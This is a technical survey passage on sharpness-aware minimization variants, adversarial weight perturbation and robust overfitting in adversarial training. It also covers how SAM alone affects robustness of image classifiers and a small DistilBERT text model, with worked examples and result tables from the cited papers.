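Taking $M$ as the identity gives SAM, $M=T^{-2}$ gives adaptive SAM, and $M=F$ gives Fisher SAM. *Navigating Potholes with Geometry-Aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) describes Riemannian SAM, a general version that permits any such metric. But for every direction in which the loss rises, some positive definite $M$ makes that direction the worst one, so the formula alone gives no reason to prefer one shape.

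### The derivative of a moving set

The ellipsoids of adaptive SAM and Fisher SAM change with $w$, as does the ball in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, so Danskin's theorem does not apply in its plain form. For adaptive SAM the substitution $v=Tu$ solves the problem. The worst-case loss becomes

$$\max_{\lVert u\rVert_2\le\rho}L(w+Tu),$$

where $u$ ranges over a fixed ball and the movement has passed into the loss. The theorem now tells us to hold $u$ fixed and differentiate everything else, including $T$. If $s$ is the gradient at the perturbed weights, component $i$ of the result is

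$$s_i+\rho\,\frac{w_ig_i}{\lVert Tg\rVert_2}\,s_i .$$

Adaptive SAM uses only $s_i$. Since $s_i$ is close to $g_i$ for small $\rho$, the omitted part is about

$$\rho\,\frac{w_ig_i^2}{\lVert Tg\rVert_2}.$$

This is first order in $\rho$, whereas the term ordinary SAM drops is second order. The difference matters because the whole correction these methods make to the ordinary gradient, $Hv$, is also first order.

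At $(1,1)$ in the example, with $\rho=0.1$, adaptive SAM's correction to the ordinary gradient has the wrong sign. Each component of the ordinary gradient is $-1$. Adaptive SAM computes $-1.056$, but the exact gradient of its worst-case loss is $-0.981$ in each component. The single ascent step finds the exact worst point here, so the whole error comes from holding $T$ fixed.

The omitted term points along $w$, so including it would shrink the weights, most strongly where the gradient is large. Smaller weights have a smaller uncertainty set, so exact descent would lower the worst-case loss partly by making the allowed perturbations smaller. Leaving the term out may therefore be an advantage.

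The term is probably small in a large network. Its size relative to $g_i$ is at most $\rho$ times $|w_ig_i|/\lVert Tg\rVert_2$. If a million weights contribute equally to $\lVert Tg\rVert_2$, this ratio is one thousandth, so with $\rho=1$ the term changes each component by at most 0.1%. It matters more if a few weights contribute most of the norm. It also shrinks as the gradient goes to zero, whereas the term that ordinary SAM drops grows near a minimum.

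Kwon and colleagues hold $T$ fixed in their update without commenting on it. Kim and colleagues ignore the derivative of the perturbation and describe the missing terms as higher-order. The missing terms are higher-order in $\rho$ for SAM's round ball, but not for an ellipsoid that changes with the weights. In the example with very small damping, the Fisher SAM update contains only half of the first-order correction. For adaptive SAM, the missing term would be easy to test, since it needs only elementwise multiplication and no further gradient.

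### Treating a layer as a matrix

A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, so another natural measure of a perturbation $E$ is how much it can change the product. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If the spectral norm of $E$ is at most $\rho$, then the change $Ex$ is never longer than $\rho\lVert x\rVert_2$. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (Zhong, Milsom and Murray, 2026) gives every matrix in the network its own spectral-norm ball.

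To find the worst perturbation, write the layer's gradient matrix $G$ in its singular value decomposition, $G=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length 1 and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values (the stretching factors). The linearized loss rises most for

$$E=\rho\,UV^\top,$$

which keeps the directions of $G$ and makes all its non-zero stretching factors equal. If $G$ has 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, $E$ has $\rho$ twice on its diagonal, just as the sign step moves both weights by $\rho$ when the gradient is $(3,4)$. The spectral step is thus the counterpart for matrices of the sign step for vectors. Zhong and colleagues approximate $UV^\top$ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, since a full decomposition at every update would take too long.

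The spectral ball does not depend on $w$, so it satisfies Danskin's condition on the set, though the worst perturbation may not be unique. The rescaling objection still applies. In the two-weight example, each layer is a matrix with one entry, so the set is a square, and at $(10,0.1)$ a perturbation of 0.1 can still set the second layer's weight to zero.

The motivation comes instead from Muon, an optimizer that updates each hidden layer's weights with a matrix of the form $UV^\top$, computed from its momentum. Developers of several large language models use it. Zhong and colleagues combined each type of perturbation with Muon and with a conventional optimizer, and trained a small vision transformer (ViT) for 300 epochs and a ResNet-50 for 120 epochs on ImageNet. The conventional optimizer was AdamW for the transformer and stochastic gradient descent with weight decay for the ResNet. The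 table gives validation accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Perturbation | ViT, AdamW | ViT, Muon | ResNet-50, SGD | ResNet-50, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.26 | 74.95 | 77.35 | 77.05 |
| Round ball for all weights together | 79.17 | 79.97 | 77.99 | 77.84 |
| Round ball for each layer | not tested | not tested | 77.67 | 77.49 |
| Spectral ball for each layer | 78.71 | 80.23 | 77.77 | 78.55 |

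The spectral perturbation gave the best result with Muon on both networks, but with a conventional optimizer it was slightly worse than the round ball. The best shape therefore depends on how the optimizer uses the gradient. For the transformer, adding the round-ball perturbation gained about five points, and switching to the spectral shape added only 0.26 more with Muon. The rows with perturbations used about twice the computation of the first row, because all runs of a network had the same number of epochs.

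Tuning could account for some of the difference between shapes. For the transformer, Zhong and colleagues tried four radii for the round ball and 24 combinations for the spectral one, which has separate radii for matrices and for other weights. They chose among them by accuracy on the same validation images they used to report their results. The ResNet comparison is stronger because the layer-wise round ball had 36 combinations to the spectral ball's 30, and still scored a full point lower with Muon. This is good evidence that the spectral norm itself helps in that setting, and that a separate budget for each layer does not explain the gain.

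Lower sharpness does not seem to explain it either. Zhong and colleagues tested a smaller transformer on CIFAR-100 and compared networks with the same gap between training and validation accuracy. Those trained with spectral perturbations were almost always sharper, even when sharpness was measured with the spectral ball. The researchers suggest that Muon keeps more of each weight matrix's directions in use, so the network can tolerate a stronger perturbation, but they leave the question open.

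They also did not test language models, where Muon is most common. *Sharpness-Aware Muon* (2026) also pairs Muon with weight perturbations, which it guides by momentum.

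## Adversarial weight perturbation: worst-case inputs and weights together

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains a network on perturbed inputs and perturbed weights in the same update. Wu and colleagues developed it because adversarially trained networks become less robust on new images if training continues too long. AWP largely prevents this and slows training by only about 8%. In the group's AutoAttack tests, it raised robust accuracy by 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points. Later methods have gained more by training larger networks on millions of synthetic images.

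### Robust overfitting

Developers usually train an image network for as long as they can, because longer training seldom lowers its accuracy on new images by much. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that during adversarial training, robust accuracy eventually falls on the test images while it keeps rising on the training images. They call this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet with a radius of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

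Catastrophic overfitting differs from robust overfitting because the model suddenly loses robustness to projected gradient descent (PGD) even on the training images. It occurs in training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Robust overfitting gets worse as the input perturbation radius grows. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), it is severe on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and much milder at 2/255.

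The simplest remedy is to stop early. Rice and colleagues showed that this alone brought plain PGD training level with TRADES, then one of the best methods. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the unmodified image:

$$\ell(w;x,y)+\beta\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_w(x)\,\Vert\,f_w(x+\delta)\big).$$

The penalty is the largest change in the network's class probabilities that a permitted perturbation can cause, and $\beta$ sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. The published robust accuracy of TRADES, 56.6%, also came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

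They also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights and two kinds of data augmentation, but none did better than early stopping. Only training on additional unlabelled images gave higher robust accuracy, and only at some epochs, because the results varied widely between epochs.

The drawback of early stopping is that the network has not finished learning. Wu and colleagues' PreAct ResNet-18 had 84% robust accuracy on the training images and 43% on the test images after 200 epochs. Around epoch 100, its robust accuracy on the training images was only about 60%. They wanted to train for all 200 epochs and still have the network do well on new images. They had found that the gap between training and test robustness tends to be smaller where the loss is flat in the weights, so they made flatness part of the objective.

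### The combined objective

AWP minimizes the robust loss at the worst nearby weights:

$$\min_w\ \max_{v\in\mathcal V}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \ell(w+v;\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

The set $\mathcal V$ limits each layer's perturbation to a fraction $\gamma$ of the size of that layer's weights:

$$\lVert v_l\rVert_2\le\gamma\,\lVert w_l\rVert_2 .$$

All the examples share one $v$, so the maximum over $v$ has to stay outside the sum. The maxima over the inputs can go inside or outside the sum, since each $\delta_i$ affects only the loss on example $i$.

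A model with one weight shows the effect of moving the maximum over $v$ inside. Its weight is $w=1$, its output is $wx$, and its loss is $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$. The two examples both have $x=1$, with targets $y=0$ and $y=2$. Each input and the weight may change by up to 0.1.

| Perturbation | Loss, target 0 | Loss, target 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Inputs only | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
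| Inputs and one shared weight change ($v=0.1$) | 0.732 | 0.510 | 0.621 |
| Inputs and a separate weight change for each example | 0.732 | 0.708 | 0.720 |

Each input moves in the direction that increases the error on its own example. Both examples share the same weight, and increasing it raises the error on the first but reduces it on the second, so the weight change adds only 0.016 to the average. If the maximum over the weight were taken inside the sum, separately for each example, the average would be 0.720, which no single weight within the permitted range can produce.

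Wu and colleagues consider the two perturbations complementary because the worst input perturbation raises the loss on a single example, whereas the worst weight perturbation has to raise it over many examples at once.

### The algorithm

With the default settings, one update works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images and move each one to a random point in its $\epsilon$-ball.
2. Take ten PGD steps on the images, using the network with weights $w$.
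3. Hold the perturbed images fixed and compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights. If $g_l$ is the part of this gradient that belongs to layer $l$, set
$$v_l=\gamma\,\lVert w_l\rVert_2\,\frac{g_l}{\lVert g_l\rVert_2}.$$
4. Compute the gradient of the same images' loss at $w+v$.
5. Subtract $v$, which restores $w$, and update $w$ with the gradient from step 4.

Steps 3 to 5 perform a sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) update on adversarial images, with a separate radius for each layer. At $\gamma=0.005$, a layer whose weights have norm 20 moves by 0.1.

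SAM doubles the computation of ordinary training, but AWP adds little to that of adversarial training. Adversarial training already needs eleven gradients per update, ten for the images and one for the weights, and AWP adds one more. That is 9% more computation, close to the 8% that Wu and colleagues measured.

The images are adversarial for $w$, but the update uses them at $w+v$, where other perturbations might raise the loss more. Wu and colleagues tried repeating steps 2 and 3 two or three times, so that each perturbation was adjusted to the other, but this helped little. Taking five or ten ascent steps on the weights instead of one also left robust accuracy almost unchanged.

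AWP scales the perturbation to each layer's weights partly because layers in a ReLU network can be rescaled without changing the network's output, which also motivated adaptive SAM. The set of permitted perturbations therefore depends on $w$, but the update ignores this dependence. If we write $v_l=\gamma\lVert w_l\rVert_2u_l$ and differentiate with $u_l$ fixed, the omitted term is at most $\gamma$ times as long as the layer's gradient, or 0.5% of its length at $\gamma=0.005$. Including the term would shrink the weights slightly.

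### Robust accuracy with and without AWP

Wu and colleagues give a PAC-Bayes argument like the one for SAM, but the main support for AWP is experimental. They trained the PreAct ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (a set of photographed digits) and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. The radius was 8/255 for $L_\infty$ and 128/255 for $L_2$. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs. "Best" is the highest robust accuracy at any checkpoint, "last" is the robust accuracy after the final epoch, and clean accuracy is for the best checkpoint.

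| | Robust, plain: best | Robust, plain: last | Robust, AWP: best | Robust, AWP: last | Clean, plain | Clean, AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 52.79 | 44.44 | 55.39 | 54.73 | 85.57 | 82.00 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 69.15 | 65.93 | 72.69 | 72.08 | 89.57 | 90.18 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ | 27.22 | 20.82 | 30.71 | 30.28 | 56.33 | 54.19 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_2$ | 41.33 | 35.27 | 45.60 | 44.66 | 62.65 | 65.07 |
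| SVHN, $L_\infty$ | 53.36 | 44.49 | 59.12 | 55.87 | 92.18 | 93.85 |
| SVHN, $L_2$ | 66.87 | 65.03 | 72.57 | 67.73 | 93.69 | 95.95 |

In every row, AWP's robust accuracy after the last epoch is higher than the best that plain adversarial training reached at any epoch. This is strong evidence because the comparison favours plain adversarial training, whose best checkpoint was selected by its accuracy on the test images. On the two CIFAR datasets, AWP lost less than a point between its best and last epochs. It did not prevent robust overfitting on SVHN, where it lost 4.8 points with $L_2$ perturbations, compared with 1.8 points for plain adversarial training.

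Wu and colleagues then added AWP to five existing methods on CIFAR-10, using larger networks (WideResNets) and the $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255. Plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART use only the CIFAR-10 images. MART also puts more weight on examples the network misclassifies. The pre-training method starts from a network trained on other data. Robust self-training (RST) labels 500,000 additional images with an ordinary network, then trains on them together with CIFAR-10 using the TRADES loss.

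| Method | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | With AWP | Clean accuracy | With AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.60 | 54.04 | 86.07 | 85.57 |
| TRADES | 53.08 | 56.17 | 84.65 | 85.36 |
| MART | 51.10 | 54.23 | 84.17 | 84.43 |
| Pre-training | 54.92 | 57.39 | 87.89 | 88.33 |
| RST | 59.53 | 60.05 | 89.69 | 88.25 |

AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, so AWP does not appear to work merely by making gradients less useful to an attacker. The improvement was smallest for RST, the method that trained on the most additional images.

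Clean accuracy rose in seven of the eleven comparisons in the two tables and fell in four, by as much as 3.6 points for the PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with $L_\infty$ perturbations. Wu and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls when the task is hard, since CIFAR images are more complicated than digits and the $L_\infty$ attack is stronger than the $L_2$ one. Zhang and colleagues likewise assume that perturbing inputs and weights together makes learning much harder. If so, a larger network should lose less accuracy, and the WideResNet lost only 0.5 points on the same task. However, the WideResNet's $\gamma$ was 0.005, while the paper gives both 0.01 and 0.005 for the smaller network, so a smaller weight perturbation might also explain the difference.

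### How large the weight perturbation should be

A larger $\gamma$ flattens the loss around the final weights and narrows the gap between training and test robustness, but the gap can narrow because training robustness falls. At $\gamma=0.02$, Wu and colleagues obtained their flattest network and smallest gap, but robust accuracy was lower on both training and test images. The network had to keep its loss low over such a wide region that it no longer fitted the adversarial images well. Values of $\gamma$ between 0.001 and 0.005 gave clear improvements with both plain adversarial training and TRADES.

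Random perturbations hardly helped at any size. Up to $\gamma=0.3$, they left the loss surface and the robust accuracy almost unchanged. At 0.6 and above they began to flatten the surface, but they made the network hard to train, and robust accuracy fell. They had to be as large as the weights themselves ($\gamma=1$) to make the surface about as flat as AWP did with a perturbation 200 times smaller ($\gamma=0.005$). This is expected if the loss rises steeply in only a few directions, as Keskar and colleagues found around sharp minima in ordinary training.

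AWP also did better than the usual ways of reducing overfitting. The next table gives robust accuracies for the PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Added to plain adversarial training | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.79 | 44.44 |
| $L_1$ penalty on the weights | 51.95 | 48.76 |
| $L_2$ penalty on the weights | 51.60 | 47.37 |
| Cutout (masking part of each image) | 52.78 | 50.37 |
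| Mixup (blending pairs of images and labels) | 52.87 | 49.76 |
| AWP | 55.39 | 54.73 |

The penalties and augmentations slow the late decline but do not raise the peak, as Rice and colleagues had also found. AWP does both.

### Perturbing the weights only for well-fitted examples

If too large a weight perturbation lowers robustness, choosing which examples determine the perturbation may help. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, grouped adversarial images by their loss and computed the weight perturbation from one group at a time. Using only images with a small loss was enough to stop robust overfitting, while using only those with a large loss did not stop it and reduced robustness. They conclude that AWP works mainly by keeping the network from memorizing adversarial images on which its loss is already small.

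Their method, robust weight perturbation, therefore ignores every image whose loss is above a threshold $c_{\min}$. For CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 18% for the correct class. Early in training, most losses are above the threshold, so the method hardly perturbs the weights. Later it takes up to ten ascent steps and stops as soon as no image is below the threshold. Unlike in AWP, robust accuracy rose with the number of steps, up to about seven.

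For the PreAct ResNet-18 at 8/255, the best robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 55.5% with AWP to 58.6% on CIFAR-10, but only from 30.9% to 31.2% on CIFAR-100. Yu and colleagues also tested WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with a second attack, Carlini and Wagner's C&W, which uses the same kind of steps as PGD but a different loss function.

| Method | Weight perturbation | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
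|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | None | 86.52 | 55.47 | 54.51 |
| | AWP | 85.67 | 58.57 | 55.78 |
| | Robust weight perturbation | 86.86 | 62.87 | 56.62 |
| TRADES | None | 84.42 | 56.05 | 53.67 |
| | AWP | 84.55 | 59.20 | 55.92 |
| | Robust weight perturbation | 86.14 | 60.45 | 58.07 |
| RST | None | 89.88 | 62.40 | 61.14 |
| | AWP | 88.01 | 63.67 | 60.55 |
| | Robust weight perturbation | 88.87 | 64.11 | 62.03 |

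With plain adversarial training, robust weight perturbation beats AWP by 4.3 points under PGD but by only 0.8 under C&W. An attacker can choose the stronger attack, so the smaller figure is the better estimate of the improvement. Much of the PGD gain probably comes from the network becoming harder to attack through the cross-entropy loss in particular. With TRADES, the advantage over AWP is 2.2 points under C&W and 1.3 under PGD, so the method seems to add real robustness there. It also gives higher clean accuracy than AWP in all three comparisons, which is consistent with the idea that AWP perturbs the weights more than necessary.

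Wu and colleagues found that AWP raised RST's accuracy under C&W from 60.5% to 61.6%, but Yu and colleagues found that AWP lowered it from 61.1% to 60.6%. AWP's benefit is thus least certain for RST, the method that trains on the most images.

### Other successors

The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) lists a version of AWP that perturbs only certain sensitive layers, to disturb the network's predictions less, and another that adapts the perturbation to each layer. AWP was first used against robust overfitting, but *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses the layer-adaptive version against catastrophic overfitting, the other failure of adversarial training. It attributes this failure to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" in individual layers and treats weight perturbation as a way to prevent them.

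*S2O* (2026) regularizes the weights without searching for a worst-case perturbation. It estimates the correlations between weights and includes them in the training objective, an approach based on a PAC-Bayes bound. The paper reports better robustness than plain adversarial training and leading alternatives.

### Synthetic images and larger networks

RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, ranks AWP against later methods under the same attack. Near the end of 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* placed Wu and colleagues' two networks fourth and tenth on CIFAR-10 at the $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255. Their $L_2$ network was third. By 2025, the two $L_\infty$ networks had dropped to 32nd and 55th in the list of downloadable models that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain in *RobustBench*. The leading network, a very large WideResNet from 2024,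 had 73.7% robust accuracy, compared with 60.0% and 56.2% for the two AWP networks.

Most of the progress in between came with more training images and larger networks. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, generated images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in a series of steps. They reached 70.7% on CIFAR-10 without using any other dataset. An earlier entry, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), also relied on synthetic images. A copy of the ranking from about 2024, which Nicholas Carlini's website includes in a test question for language models under the title *Initial Query*, gives the number of synthetic images for each entry:

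| Entry | Network | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with AWP | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 85.36 | 56.17 |
| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* | PreAct ResNet-18 | 100 million synthetic | 87.35 | 58.50 |
| RST with AWP | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 real | 88.25 | 60.04 |
| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* | WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million synthetic | 87.50 | 63.38 |
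| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million synthetic | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 |

With the same WideResNet-28-10, Wang and colleagues' result is 7.3 points higher than the one with AWP, a difference more than twice AWP's largest gain under AutoAttack. Even the small PreAct ResNet-18 with synthetic images is more robust than the much larger WideResNet-34-10 with AWP and no additional data. The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number, since Wang and colleagues beat the 2021 entry with a fifth as many images.

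The ranking does not record which of these entries also perturbed the weights, so it is unclear whether synthetic data replaced AWP or supplemented it. AWP may help less when combined with synthetic data, because a network trained on twenty million images, 400 times the CIFAR-10 training set, sees each image much less often and has less opportunity to memorize it. Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. AWP gained 3.1 points with TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone but only 0.5 with RST, which uses the same loss and more images.

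*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) presents another use for diffusion models. It trains a classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model, and reports consistent improvements across datasets. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure of adversarial training and names early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. It also discusses distillation, in which a small network learns robustness from a larger one.

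AWP also appears in *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), which is about making vision-language models robust during fine-tuning. The paper gives the full algorithm and allows one or several ascent steps on the weights. These models are far larger than the networks on which Wu and colleagues tested AWP, and their fine-tuning starts from weights already trained on a great many images. The gains on CIFAR-10, where a network starts from random weights and trains on the same 50,000 images 200 times, are therefore a poor guide to what AWP would add here.

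## What sharpness-aware minimization alone does for adversarial inputs

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) never perturbs inputs during training, but it produces networks that are harder to fool with very small input changes than ordinarily trained ones, without losing clean accuracy. The benefit disappears at the perturbation radii researchers usually test, and adversarial training gives much more robustness even at very small radii.

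### Robust accuracy without adversarial inputs

Zhang and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and attacked it with AutoAttack at an $L_2$ radius of 32/255. The table gives some of their CIFAR-100 accuracies in percent:

| Training method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| SGD | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.1$ | 77.7 | 19.6 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 78.7 | 25.4 |
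| SAM, $\rho=0.5$ | 77.8 | 30.1 |
| Adversarial training, $L_2$ radius 16/255 | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial training, $L_\infty$ radius 1/255 | 72.1 | 58.6 |
| Adversarial training, $L_\infty$ radius 8/255 | 58.3 | 52.4 |

The paper opens by comparing SAM with Adam, and SAM's robust accuracy is 22 points higher. SGD is the better baseline, because switching from Adam to SGD gains 8 of those points. SAM at $\rho=0.4$ adds the other 14 and raises clean accuracy by 2.2 points. On CIFAR-10, SAM with the same radius raises robust accuracy from SGD's 31.7% to 51.8%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged.

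For $\rho=0.3$ on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues give a robust accuracy of 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another. The higher figure is probably a misprint, since it exceeds the 53.5% they report under projected gradient descent (PGD), a weaker attack.

The size of the gain depends on the network. In a comparison of architectures on CIFAR-10, SAM added 11.9 points of robust accuracy to the PreAct ResNet-18 but only 2.4 to a WideResNet and 2.9 to a vision transformer. On two segmentation tasks, in which a network labels every pixel, SAM improved the score under attack by one to three points.

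### Adversarial training at very small radii

An $L_2$ radius of 32/255 is a quarter of the usual 128/255. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR image, changes each by about 0.6/255, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

Adversarial training with an $L_\infty$ radius of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one, reached 58.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, more than twice that of SAM at $\rho=0.4$. Its clean accuracy was 6.6 points lower than SAM's. With an $L_2$ radius of 16/255, the difference in clean accuracy was 4.4 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest SAM as a substitute for adversarial training only where clean accuracy matters more than robustness.

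On CIFAR-10, even that case is weak. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, used ten-step PGD at an $L_2$ radius of 32/255:

| Training method, CIFAR-10 | Clean | Robust under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.6 | 51.7 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 94.7 | 64.4 |
| Adversarial training, $L_2$ radius 16/255 | 94.5 | 84.5 |

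Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 33 points here and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points. SAM raised robust accuracy by 13 points. With a smaller $\rho$, SAM reached a clean accuracy of 95.6%, about a point above the other methods.

Both papers also argue that SAM takes less computation than adversarial training with ten-step PGD, but ten steps are probably unnecessary at such small radii. The one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes about as much computation as SAM, and it matched PGD at radii up to 6/255 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests on CIFAR-10.

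Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) gave the highest robust accuracy in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Zhang and colleagues. Trained at an $L_2$ radius of 128/255, it reached 86.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 89.7% clean accuracy. SAM's advantage over AWP is about five points of clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not try AWP with a small input radius, which might preserve more clean accuracy.

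An earlier paper on ImageNet comes closer to such a test. *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (2021) combines SAM with FGSM training at a radius of 2/255. It reports that, in networks without convolutions, SAM improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD at the same radius.

### Results at the usual radius

SAM's advantage shrinks quickly as the attack gets stronger. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Wei and colleagues, SAM at $\rho=0.4$ raised robust accuracy from 39.6% to 56.1% at an $L_\infty$ radius of 1/255, but only from 8.9% to 15.6% at 2/255.

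Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment independently with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and continued to larger radii. They used 100 steps of targeted PGD, which pushes each image towards one chosen wrong class. The table gives robust accuracies in percent:

| $L_\infty$ radius of the attack | SGD | SAM, $\rho=0.3$ | Adversarial training |
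|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5 | 79.1 | not reported |
| 3/255 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 83.2 |
| 5/255 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 78.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 61.6 |

SAM helps against tiny perturbations, as the first row shows, but not against perturbations of 5/255 or above. A targeted attack is usually easier to resist than one that accepts any wrong class, so AutoAttack would not make SAM look better at 8/255.

A larger $\rho$ might extend the benefit to larger attacks. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was still rising at $\rho=0.5$, but clean accuracy had already started to fall. According to *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026), SAM with a large $\rho$ also soon enters a flat region where the gradients are very small, and training stalls before the loss becomes low, so the network can be very flat and still classify badly.

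### Whether the attacks merely fail

A network can appear robust because its input gradients are too small or too irregular for an attack such as PGD to follow. For example, cross-entropy loss is almost flat where the network assigns nearly all the probability to the correct class. Attacks that need no gradients, or that use a different loss, then find adversarial examples that PGD misses.

The results of Zhang and colleagues give little sign that this explains SAM's gain. PGD does overestimate robustness in their tests, but about as much for SGD as for SAM:

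| $L_2$ radius 32/255 | PGD | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SGD | 41.5 | 31.7 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 58.6 | 51.8 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-100, SGD | 17.0 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100, SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 31.8 | 25.4 | 6.4 |

AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack. SAM also helped against Pixle, another gradient-free attack that rearranges pixels, though it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 10.0% to 14.3%.

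Zhang and colleagues found support for the same conclusion in text. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then tested it against two word-level attacks that search without gradients. SAM reduced the success rate of one attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of the other from 84.1% to 74.5%, while clean accuracy stayed about the same. Adding adversarial examples from one of these attacks to the training data helped against that attack but barely helped against the other, or even made the model more vulnerable to it. The test used only one small dataset, but SAM helped against both attacks without training on examples from either.

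The robustness did not extend to ordinary image damage. On CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions, SAM at $\rho=0.3$ averaged 32.6% accuracy, below SGD's 34.9%. These figures may be unreliable, because an adversarially trained network with 84.5% clean accuracy scored only 16.1% on brightened images in the same test, where guessing would score about 10%.

If the robustness to tiny perturbations is real, it must come from larger margins, smaller input gradients or both. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. To first order, an attack succeeds when its radius times the dual norm of the margin's input gradient exceeds the margin. Doubling all the scores doubles both the margin and its gradient without changing which attacks succeed, so a larger margin is not enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues did not measure margins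 and gradients separately, but they argue that training against weight changes should make a network less sensitive to input changes.

### One layer: changing the weights or the input

Take a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$. A change $V$ in the weights and a change $\delta$ in the input both shift the layer's output:

$$(W+V)x=Wx+Vx,\qquad W(x+\delta)=Wx+W\delta .$$

Zhang and colleagues reason that if the later layers can tolerate the shift $Vx$, they should also tolerate the shift $W\delta$. For a single example the two shifts can be made equal by choosing

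$$V=\frac{W\delta\,x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}.$$

Suppose $W=(2,-1)$, $x=(3,4)$ and $\delta=(0.1,-0.1)$. The input change $\delta$ raises the output by 0.3. The weight change $V=(0.036,0.048)$ raises it by the same amount. $V$ has a length of only 0.06, but that is enough because the input it multiplies has length 5.

If $W$ is the first layer of a network, the equivalence is exact at any depth, since the later layers receive the same numbers in both cases. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, give the corresponding inequality for gradients, which they trace to earlier work by Ma and Ying. For a network with output $f$,

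$$\lVert\nabla_x f\rVert_2\le\frac{\lVert W\rVert_2}{\lVert x\rVert_2}\,\lVert\nabla_W f\rVert_F ,$$

where $\lVert W\rVert_2$ is the spectral norm and the subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of squared entries. A network whose output depends only weakly on its first-layer weights therefore cannot depend very strongly on its input. But the inequality gives only an upper limit, and the factor $\lVert W\rVert_2/\lVert x\rVert_2$ varies from one network to another. Chen and colleagues point out that the inequality does not explain by itself why flatter networks would be less sensitive to their inputs.

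SAM also does not impose the condition that the argument needs, because it applies the same weight perturbation to a group of images. Their average loss can stay low under that perturbation even if a change tailored to one image would raise that image's loss greatly. In the example, the weight change $V$ has no effect on a second input $(4,-3)$, because the products cancel.

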